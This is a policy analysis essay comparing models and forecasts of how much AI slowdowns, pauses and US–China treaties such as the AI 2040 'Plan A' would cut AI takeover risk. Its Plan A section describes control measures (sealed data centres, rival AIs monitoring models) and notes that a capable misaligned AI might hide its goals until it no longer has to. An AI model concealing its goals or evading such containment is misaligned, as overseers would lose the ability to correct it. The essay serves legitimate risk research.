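The 4.1 percent is the lowest figure for a rule of this kind in these papers, but it depends the most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows steadily. Over 69 months at the fitted rate, safety knowledge would cut hazard by a factor of about 380, compared with about 5 over 18 months. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later progress is slower, but the main version of Gan's model leaves this out. The extra 51 months are also more than four times the one-year slowdown that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can manage alone, so a slowdown this long would need other countries to join. Gan studies agreements between countries in a separate paper.

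One company slowing down on its own achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway. Gan also expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

### The case for faster development

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept that faster technological progress may raise the annual risk of catastrophe in the short run. But they argue that speeding up technology across the board still lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each level of technology and because richer societies, which are willing to give up more for safety, make themselves safe sooner.

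*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier model by Aschenbrenner with the same tradeoff, in which growth makes each year more dangerous but can reduce the number of dangerous years.

In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation is also dangerous if a risky technology already exists, though much earlier work treated it as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

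Their accounting is close to Gan's. They also separate state risk from transition risk, the risk of moving to new technology. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that running dangerous experiments sooner does not change the total transition risk unless the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. In that case faster growth is more dangerous, but they say the safest rate of growth is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

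When Gan sets learning to zero, slower research raises the risk for the same reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give. Which model applies depends on whether safety knowledge can keep growing while capability research slows. Gan assumes it can, because a company can move compute from capability research to safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity, so slowing it also slows the inventions that would make people safer. If safety knowledge depended only on the level of capability, and not on time or effort, a slowdown in Gan's model would add state hazard without reducing any other risk.

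Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a rule that limits capability research at a few companies and leaves safety research alone. A rule that stopped all large-scale computing or led companies to dismiss their safety staff would be closer to the other case.

Researchers may be able to do only part of the safety work before they have stronger models to study. Gan tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops applying. In this version, a one-year pause works best if it begins after about nine months, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent if it begins immediately. Either pause leaves far less risk than no pause.

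Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also covers dangers that Gan leaves out. If advanced AI would help prevent engineered plagues or nuclear war, delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Suppose these dangers carry a catastrophic hazard of 0.2 percent a year, an invented figure, and that AI would remove all of it. A one-year pause would then add about 0.2 percentage points of risk. A pause that removes 63 percent of AI's own hazard, as in the fall from 75 to 40 percent, would still reduce total risk if the starting risk from AI were above roughly 0.3 percent. If the pause removed only 5 percent of the hazard, the starting risk would have to be above about 4 percent.

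### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Governments would have to choose a rule before they know how fast safety researchers learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator in a similar position. A company is scaling up a technology that may turn out good or bad and that nobody can scale back down. People learn about the technology by using more of it and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others.

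They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The limit caps how far the technology may grow in each period, and the cap changes as evidence comes in. A company can still go slower than the cap if it privately learns bad news, but it cannot go faster, even if it cares too little about the danger. Among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The result still holds if the extra time can make a dangerous technology safe.

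Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate how much risk such a limit would remove, so their paper cannot narrow Gan's ranges. It does suggest a way to avoid the worst entries in the table, which come from rules that keep slowing research even when researchers learn very little from the extra time. A government that could see this happening could change the limit, but it would first need to measure what safety research achieves, the same quantity Gan had to assume.

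## A ten-year delay by international agreement

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could halt its own research for about a year before Chinese companies caught up. A longer delay would need China's agreement. Two sets of estimates suggest that about ten extra years could prevent most AI takeovers. Neither set isolates the effect of the delay, and the people who made them think governments will probably not agree to such a delay.

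### Takeover risk at five levels of effort

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the chance of an AI takeover at five levels of political will (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025).

| Plan | Who acts, and how much time they gain for safety work | Takeover risk | Odds of this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement: about 10 years | 7% | 5% |
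| B | The US government: 1 to 3 years | 13% | 10% |
| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead: 2 to 9 months | 20% | 25% |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little compute | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | 75% | 15% |

Charbel Raphael, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum, posted the odds in a table in his critique of the plans. Weighted by those odds, the overall takeover risk is 38 percent.

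In Plan E hardly anyone works on the problem, so the main task is to persuade people to care. Plan D is roughly today's world, which *The current bottleneck is political will* describes as having perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. They try to get useful safety research out of AI systems and prepare to hand later safety work over to those systems. In Plan C the leading company spends its whole lead on this research and preparation, then hands over quickly, with methods that may be crude. Plan B gives researchers a year or more of focused work. Only Plan A leaves time for large investments in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.

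Moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 38 percentage points and removes 88 percent of the cumulative hazard. Not all of this reduction comes from a treaty, because the plans also differ in how much compute goes to safety, how many people work on it and how seriously company leaders take it. Of the 68 points between Plan E and Plan A, 55 come from the steps up to Plan C, which a careful company could take without any law. If companies were going to behave as in Plan C anyway, a treaty would lower the risk by 13 percentage points.

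*The current bottleneck is political will* gives a reason to credit regulation with more than that. Most good safety practices are basic ideas that researchers have known from the start, but competitive pressure keeps companies from adopting them, so someone has to enforce them. On this view, few companies would reach Plan C on their own.

The scenarios behind the five figures may also differ in how dangerous AI looks. Governments are more likely to sign a strong agreement after frightening incidents, and those incidents would make companies more careful too. The 7 percent therefore applies to a world where governments and companies already take the problem seriously. It may be too low if most companies resent the agreement and try to get around it.

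Charbel Raphael's main objection to Plan B is that a country that slows down alone may not get its one to three years, because China is close behind. In a short reply, Greenblatt mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate the risk again, accounting for this problem, and it raised the risk under Plan B from 13 to about 27 percent, with a range of 15 to 45. The new estimate is weak evidence because a chatbot made it at a critic's request, but the objection is sound. If 27 percent is right, agreement with China would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points more than American action alone, instead of 6.

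### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement in far more detail. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. The scenario borrows the name "Plan A". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi credits Greenblatt, among others, with the scenario, so the group's estimates are not independent of the ones above.

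The two countries make their deal in 2029. In the early 2030s they let companies train stronger models under a shared capability limit that they raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is as good as the best human experts, and spend about five years using that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Under the plan, the economy would double about once a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work. A "citizen's dividend" would support everyone else. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down", which gives the wrong impression of life under the plan.

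The delay would end in 2040, six years before the end of the near term, so it lowers near-term risk only if people use the decade to make AI safer.

In a late-July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained why he expects they would. A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer has to, so researchers cannot rely on fixing failures as they appear. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve this problem, and that even a decade probably would not be if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AIs doing the research and thinking a hundred times faster than people.

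Researchers would need trustworthy AI to make AI trustworthy. Plan A tries to get around this problem by first relying on control, which means keeping the systems in places they cannot leave. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for memory sticks, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do. Nobody expects these measures to hold a superintelligence, so the pause comes when AI reaches the level of human experts.

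What people do during a delay probably matters more than how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce risk far more than a ten-year one that stops AI at a low level of capability, with little spending on safety. A slowdown that starts too early can even leave the world worse off, because it uses up political support while companies accumulate chips.

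### Checking that both sides comply

The two countries would not trust each other, so each has to be able to see what the other is doing. Plan A relies on the fact that training advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories can make. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps:

- Both governments take joint control of the supply of new chips.
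- They find the existing chips, most of which sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records help to locate the others.
- They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other side's chips are doing.

The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

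Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo pushed for publication, while some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He does not trust the auditors, and he expects open research to advance safety faster.

The technology to verify compliance with such an agreement is not ready. Astral Codex Ten says it would take one to two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more cautious, concluding that governments could verify compliance with rules on large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One workable scheme would need special monitoring hardware in every data centre and a jointly checked facility that can run computations on secret data without revealing it.

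Chips are harder to count because American export controls have led buyers to smuggle them into China. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they all are, and so might be unable to prove it was keeping a deal even if it wanted one. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

If China hid the missing 1.5 percent and used it to build the most dangerous AI it could, the group calculates that the project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Gan's model of the takeoff gives some idea why. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would work at about 12 percent of full speed. The hidden project might still steal ideas from the open ones, which is one of the group's reasons for not letting those run too fast either.

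An agreement based on counting chips would stop working if a better algorithm made it possible to build dangerous AI with only the chips in a university laboratory. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued that if scientists publish freely, someone will probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and no inspector could find every small cluster. The reader wanted to forbid researchers from sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it without the other noticing. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't remove the danger.

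### What happens if the agreement fails

A failed agreement could be worse than none, because companies would keep building data centres while it lasted. Kokotajlo gives the example of a company that in 2029 is a year away from superintelligence. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the extra chips and the progress made in the meantime might let the company finish in about a month.

Plan A would address this by destroying the new data centres if the agreement broke down. One method is a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. More crudely, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then seize the other's data centres with less risk of starting a war, because they would be far from the owner's territory. The group suggests using both methods, though someone might hack the codes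 and Canadian voters might not want thousands of Chinese data centres. If Canadians object, Kokotajlo suggests finding another country.

The value of the agreement depends on how likely it is to hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 60 percent without a deal, 10 percent with one that holds and 80 percent with one that collapses. Signing then lowers the risk if the deal has at least a 29 percent chance of holding. If destroying the new chips cut the risk after a collapse to 60 percent, signing would lower the risk even if the deal had only a small chance of holding.

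The group has tested versions of these events in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average, though not always well. In roughly two games, the players limited compute without requiring open research. They made little progress on safety over several years, and then a new administration lifted the limits and lost control of the AI.

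War games can show a plausible way for a plan to fail, which is worth taking seriously, but they provide little evidence of how often the plan would work. The person who plays the AI decides whether it is trustworthy, so the results partly reflect what the players already believe.

### The chance of adoption

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He gives no exact figure for the risk without a deal, but thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions.

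A plan's effect is the reduction in risk if governments adopt it. Its expected effect is that reduction multiplied by the chance that they do. The table compares the two for three starting points. Greenblatt's figures are for AI takeover only, while Kokotajlo's 15 percent seems to cover every kind of catastrophe. The 60 percent is an assumption that fits his "more likely than not". The 75 percent comes from the group's example of an American takeoff.

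| Starting point | Risk without a deal | Risk with a deal | Effect if adopted | Expected effect at 5% odds | Expected effect at 20% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan D | 45% | 7% | 38 points | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Assumed 60 percent | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 2.3 points | 9.0 points |
| The group's takeoff example | 75% | 15% | 60 points | 3.0 points | 12.0 points |

The effect if adopted is the relevant figure for a president deciding whether to sign. For someone forecasting the overall risk, it is the expected effect, which is much smaller. For a campaigner, it is the effect of making adoption more likely. Raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by 0.4 to 0.6 points, minus whatever harm a badly made deal might do.

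Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably the less willing partner, because it is ahead and may feel no need to stop. China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously yet and may think their position will improve with time. He expects them to become more interested in an agreement if they see more AI accidents, or if they conclude that the American advantage in chips will keep them behind.

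He also now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first, instead of starting with the deal as the scenario does, because this would make its offer to China more credible. These limits would also do some good immediately, which matters because Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, a year before the deal in the scenario.

Greenblatt also thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for. He thinks even a partial or poorly run version would help, because inspection and open research provide much of the benefit on their own. If he is right, the expected effect is larger than the table shows, since governments may settle for a weaker version that still reduces risk. However, the war games in which players left out open research suggest that governments may not be able to drop that part safely.

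### A stricter treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, would stop AI development earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could resume without the risk of extinction, war or large-scale misuse.

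Both proposals need the two countries to inspect each other. Under Plan A, companies build AI as capable as the best human experts during the delay, and that AI then does much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues would instead prevent companies from building systems dangerous enough to need that kind of control. Their restrictions on research also partly answer the objection about better algorithms, though laboratories are harder to inspect than data centres.

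Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. In comments that Zvi quotes, he predicts that people and AI systems working together on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. The right answer might be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and people would be unlikely to accept that conclusion after years of effort. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to shut development down.

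The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse sooner. Companies would get little from a shutdown and would keep wanting to restart. A covert project might also catch up, whereas under Plan A the inspected projects can move just fast enough to stay ahead. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if a shutdown turned out easier to agree on and maintain.

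One contributor to the project favours a compromise that allows better algorithms but severely limits the supply of chips, and thinks it would often gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo's own reasoning supports part of this. If a deal that allows new chips fails, companies can use those chips at once, but if the deal has prevented their production, companies need years to build them.

A ten-year delay could turn much of the near-term risk into long-term risk. None of these sources gives a figure for takeover risk under a shutdown, so readers can't tell from them whether a shutdown would save more people in the end than Plan A.

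### How growing compute weakens an agreement

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a second country to the model of safety research and asks how long a pause can last before one side has reason to cheat. The follower country starts six months behind the leader and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it would have less to copy as it got closer.

In the model, the risk is 80 percent if the two countries race. If both pause and keep working on safety, it falls to 27 percent with a one-year pause and 7 percent with a two-year pause. These results assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff, for example because that country can then defend the whole world. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff afterwards, the risk with a two-year pause is 79 percent.

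Compute keeps growing during the pause. Neither country's AI improves, but a country that decided to cheat could advance faster the later it started. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, and the leader's time to notice and respond shrinks with it.

Gan represents the temptation to cheat with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, but if the other side finds out in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0. If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of *m* per month and have *w* months to do it, the chance that they miss it is e^(−mw). Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

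2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which means that *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise, and inspections cost money. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, and Gan sets the cost of inspection at 27 × *m*, so neither will pay for more than *m* = 1.5/27, or 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed | Worth paying for? |
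|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could never begin. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research and allow inspectors to verify it.

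The payoffs and the cost of inspection are made up, and Gan says they are not estimates, so the result doesn't mean that a real treaty would last a year and a half. The model does show that a treaty can become harder to keep even while both sides obey it and the visible gap between them stays the same. It is also harder to keep if the rivals are more alike, since a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

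In the model, surprisingly little inspection is enough to deter cheating. A 32 percent chance of discovery is sufficient because a government that is caught loses so much. But a government that cheated anyway would have about a two-in-three chance of going undetected. People worried about extinction would want much better odds of catching it, which would require more expensive inspection.

Plan A's pause at the level of human experts would last about five years, past all of these dates. But Gan's example leaves out two features of the plan. Nearly all chips would be under inspection, whereas a follower in the model can secretly use all of its research compute. And growing compute would help a cheater much less if the new chips stopped working whenever a country broke the deal. Gan's result is therefore a strong argument for destroying data centres, the strangest part of Plan A, and a reason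 to doubt any pause that leaves this out.

Inspections may also get easier. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the agreement could become more stable over time, because AI systems will get better at enforcing promises, and reliable lie detection would let leaders prove their intentions. That would slow or even reverse the erosion, but it depends on inventions that will not exist when the agreement has to begin.

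Gan also finds that a very dangerous race can make the agreement harder to enforce. If the risk is the takeoff model's 80 percent instead of the lower, invented figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting, since joining the race would probably kill everyone. The rival would know this, so the threat to resume racing would not deter it. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Threatening to destroy the rival's data centres avoids part of this problem, because carrying out that threat does not require racing.

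### The case against a long delay

The simplest objection comes from people who do not expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, finds the scenario implausible and doubts that superintelligent AI would be anywhere near all-powerful. Zvi disagrees with that premise but agrees that someone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A, because it would then impose large costs to prevent a danger that was not coming.

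For people who do expect superintelligence, the delay postpones whatever good it would do. The AI Futures Project replies that most of the benefits would arrive anyway, because AI as good as the best human experts could cure diseases and make people rich during the delay. This argument works better for Plan A than for a shutdown. It also depends on very fast economic growth, and Zvi, who is sympathetic, thinks the group's projections are too optimistic.

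The most serious drawback of a delay is that people would die during the wait. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 7 percent of everyone now alive would die in ten years. If superintelligence could end death from disease and old age as soon as it arrived, the delay would cause most of those deaths. In a 2026 paper on timing, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He argues that for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

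Whether ten years is too long for people now alive depends on the starting risk. If Greenblatt's estimates are taken literally and a takeover would kill everyone, 55 percent of them could expect to survive without the delay. With it, 93 percent would live through the wait and 93 percent of those would survive the arrival of superintelligence, or about 86 percent in all. The delay would save far more people than would die during it.

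If the delay always removed 88 percent of the risk, as in that example, it would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it whenever the starting risk was above about 8 percent. If it removed only 30 percent, the threshold would be about 22 percent. The case for delay would be much stronger if people not yet born were counted, since a catastrophe could prevent them from ever living. Cures that AI found during the pause would also strengthen it. Someone who puts the starting risk at 2 percent and cares mainly about people alive today would still have good reason to oppose a ten-year wait.

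Other dangers that advanced AI might prevent, such as nuclear war, also limit how long a delay is worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten expects AI risk to fall with each year of safety work while these other risks add up, until waiting longer does more harm than good. It expects that point to come after decades, which would allow Plan A but not a permanent ban.

Critics of Plan A also object to the power it would give governments. Two governments would control the supply of chips and decide how capable AI may become, which might help a president who wanted to become a dictator. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this worry, Kokotajlo called it "totally false". He thinks dictatorship is most likely when one company or government gets so far ahead that nobody can check its power. Slower progress lets others catch up, and open research would make it hard to give AI systems secret loyalties.

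That seems right about the danger of racing but too confident about Plan A. In one of the group's own war games, researchers made AI safe, but the American president then became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. Greenblatt's 7 percent does not include outcomes like this. Charbel Raphael puts the chance of extreme concentration of power, or of people gradually losing influence, at around 40 percent, twice the figure for scheming AI. A treaty could greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover and still leave much of the risk from these other outcomes.

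Finally, a halt might never end. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until development is safe, and Plan A also allows the pause to continue if researchers have not solved the problem by 2040. Officials might never find the evidence of safety good enough, because they would be blamed if AI caused a disaster but get little credit if it led to a cure.

History gives more reason to expect a halt to break down than to last. The arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but ran out in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. The AI Futures Project rejects a shutdown mainly because it expects one to break down. Growing compute and the money that companies could make by restarting add to the pressure to end a halt. A permanent halt would need every later American and Chinese government to renew it.

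## Forecasts made on condition that rules are adopted

The risk figures for Plan A come from people who designed it or want something like it. Panels of forecasters have less of a stake in any one proposal, and a few have estimated the probability of dangerous developments with and without particular rules. The difference between two such probabilities usually doesn't show what the rule would achieve, because governments are more likely to adopt strict rules when AI already looks dangerous.

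### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 20 AI experts, AI policy experts and professional forecasters took part. Aldred (2023) reports the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* and warns against treating them as authoritative. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so one person changing their answer could move a median a long way.

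Much of the discussion was about programs such as Auto-GPT, then a few weeks old, which run a language model in a loop so it can plan and carry out tasks. Participants considered whether such an agent might improve the software around the model (its "wrapper"), become more capable as a result, and then improve the wrapper again. One rule against this, an API restriction, would stop a model from sending requests to itself through the interface that other programs use. Another, an export control, would ban anyone in the United States from publishing a model above a set level of ability.

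| Event | Condition | Chance without the condition | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents improve their own wrappers | API restrictions | 90% | 67% | −23 points |
| Agents improve their own wrappers | API restrictions and export controls | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| More than ten frontier developers in 2030 | Compute restrictions | 51% | 68% | +17 points |
| US compute restrictions by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 10% | 30% | +20 points |

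Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that API restrictions would remove 52 percent of the cumulative hazard of self-improvement, and that the two rules together would remove 60 percent. But an agent improving its wrapper is far less serious than a catastrophe. The workshop's forecast was a 2 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even if every such catastrophe had to begin with an agent improving its wrapper, API restrictions that worked only by preventing this would lower that chance to about 1.5 percent.

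Participants expected compute restrictions to increase the number of frontier developers because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. More developers might intensify the race, but the group that discussed this thought the slowdown in capabilities would probably matter more.

### How the policy forecasts turned out

Several of the workshop's deadlines have passed or are a few weeks away.

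| Forecast | Chance given in 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Happened, later revoked |
| US president publicly opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5% | Did not happen |
| Chinese president does so by 2025 | 5% | Did not happen |
| Limits on compute capacity by 2027 | 15% | None in force |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | None in force |
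| Three of the largest companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Unsettled |
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Happened |

The participants were right to be pessimistic about strict rules. In September 2026 Congress was still far from passing any guardrails and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The California bill to cap research compute would not take effect until April 2027. But the participants underestimated the chance of a disclosure rule. Less than six months after the workshop, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

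The answer to the question about a joint commitment may depend on the question's exact wording. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act in September, but this is different from promising to limit their own models.

The government has also used export controls on AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order lasted 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It covered one company's closed models, whereas the workshop's question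 was about a general ban on publishing powerful ones.

None of this tests the 67 or 60 percent forecasts, which apply only if governments adopt the rules, and governments haven't. If they had, the 90 percent forecast for a world without the rules would have become untestable. People can test at most one forecast in each pair, so a good record of predicting whether rules will pass is little evidence that someone can judge what the rules would do.

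### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) presents a larger and more recent panel's forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The panel included AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public, who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The report defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which excludes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

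The experts gave one forecast for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The institute had used the same threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters worked in teams, argued with one another and revised their answers. Their last updates came on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, gives medians for superforecasters and AI experts.

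| Group | Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave about the same long-run figures as the 2022 experts had given without any assumption. This may not mean that anyone became less worried, because the two panels had different members and only 30 AI experts answered in 2022.

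The gap between slow and rapid progress is more useful for judging rules. By 2050, the panel's closest date to the end of the near term, the risk is 4 percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress, and the cumulative hazard is 80 percent lower. By 2100, the difference in risk is 8 points. If a rule on research made slow progress 30 percentage points more likely and rapid progress 30 points less likely (invented figures), it would, on a literal reading, reduce the risk through 2100 by 2.4 points.

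That reading assumes that progress slowed by law is as safe as progress that is slow because AI is hard to improve. Progress slowed by law could be safer or more dangerous, depending on how researchers and companies use the extra time. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not afterwards, so a three-year pause and a lasting limit could both count as slow progress.

The slow scenario also assumes that AI keeps advancing. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even this scenario, as an earlier round described it, comes close to fully human-level AI by 2030. If so, a strict cap might keep AI less capable than in any scenario the experts considered, and the forecast of 1 percent by 2050 would be too high for a world with that cap.

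Some of the experts' forecasts already account for regulation. People who doubted that deaths would reach 10 percent of humanity wrote that smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. Teams in the 2022 tournament made the same argument, and others replied that regulation would fail. The forecasts therefore don't estimate the risk without regulation, so they can't be used as a baseline from which to subtract the effect of a new rule.

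The panel forecast whether governments would restrict AI, but it did not give the chance of catastrophe with and without a particular law. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' median was 25 percent by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034.

Two events nearly resolved this question within weeks. The June order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but the institute did not count it because the models were already public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Whether a request counts as a restriction is debatable, since the government's vetting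 scheme was formally voluntary. Some panellists had forecast late dates because they expected voluntary restraint by companies to make government action unnecessary, and the OpenAI case looks like a mixture of voluntary restraint and government action.

### A survey with and without mitigations

The closest a large panel has come to a direct comparison is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts gave probabilities under "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts.

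| Source of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 47% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 46% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 49% |

These probabilities are far higher than the other panels' because the threshold for counting an event was far lower. An event qualified if it caused a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses even without any deaths. The categories overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some events twice.

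Experts thought that ordinary, affordable measures would remove about half of the risk from these sources. That is encouraging, but the measures included voluntary work by companies, and the question did not mention a ban, a cap or a halt. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. People who work on AI risk may also be inclined to answer that mitigations work.

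This design is better than the workshop's in one respect. The experts compared two versions of the next five years side by side, and the wording gave them little reason to think the version with mitigations began in a more dangerous world.

### When danger causes the rule

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a post on the blog Dynomight, illustrates the problem using a hypothetical climate treaty. Suppose the treaty does nothing, but voters demand it after rising emissions have visibly damaged the climate. Forecasters who know this will give a higher chance of rising emissions if the treaty passes than if it doesn't. Their forecasts are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the treaty raises emissions.

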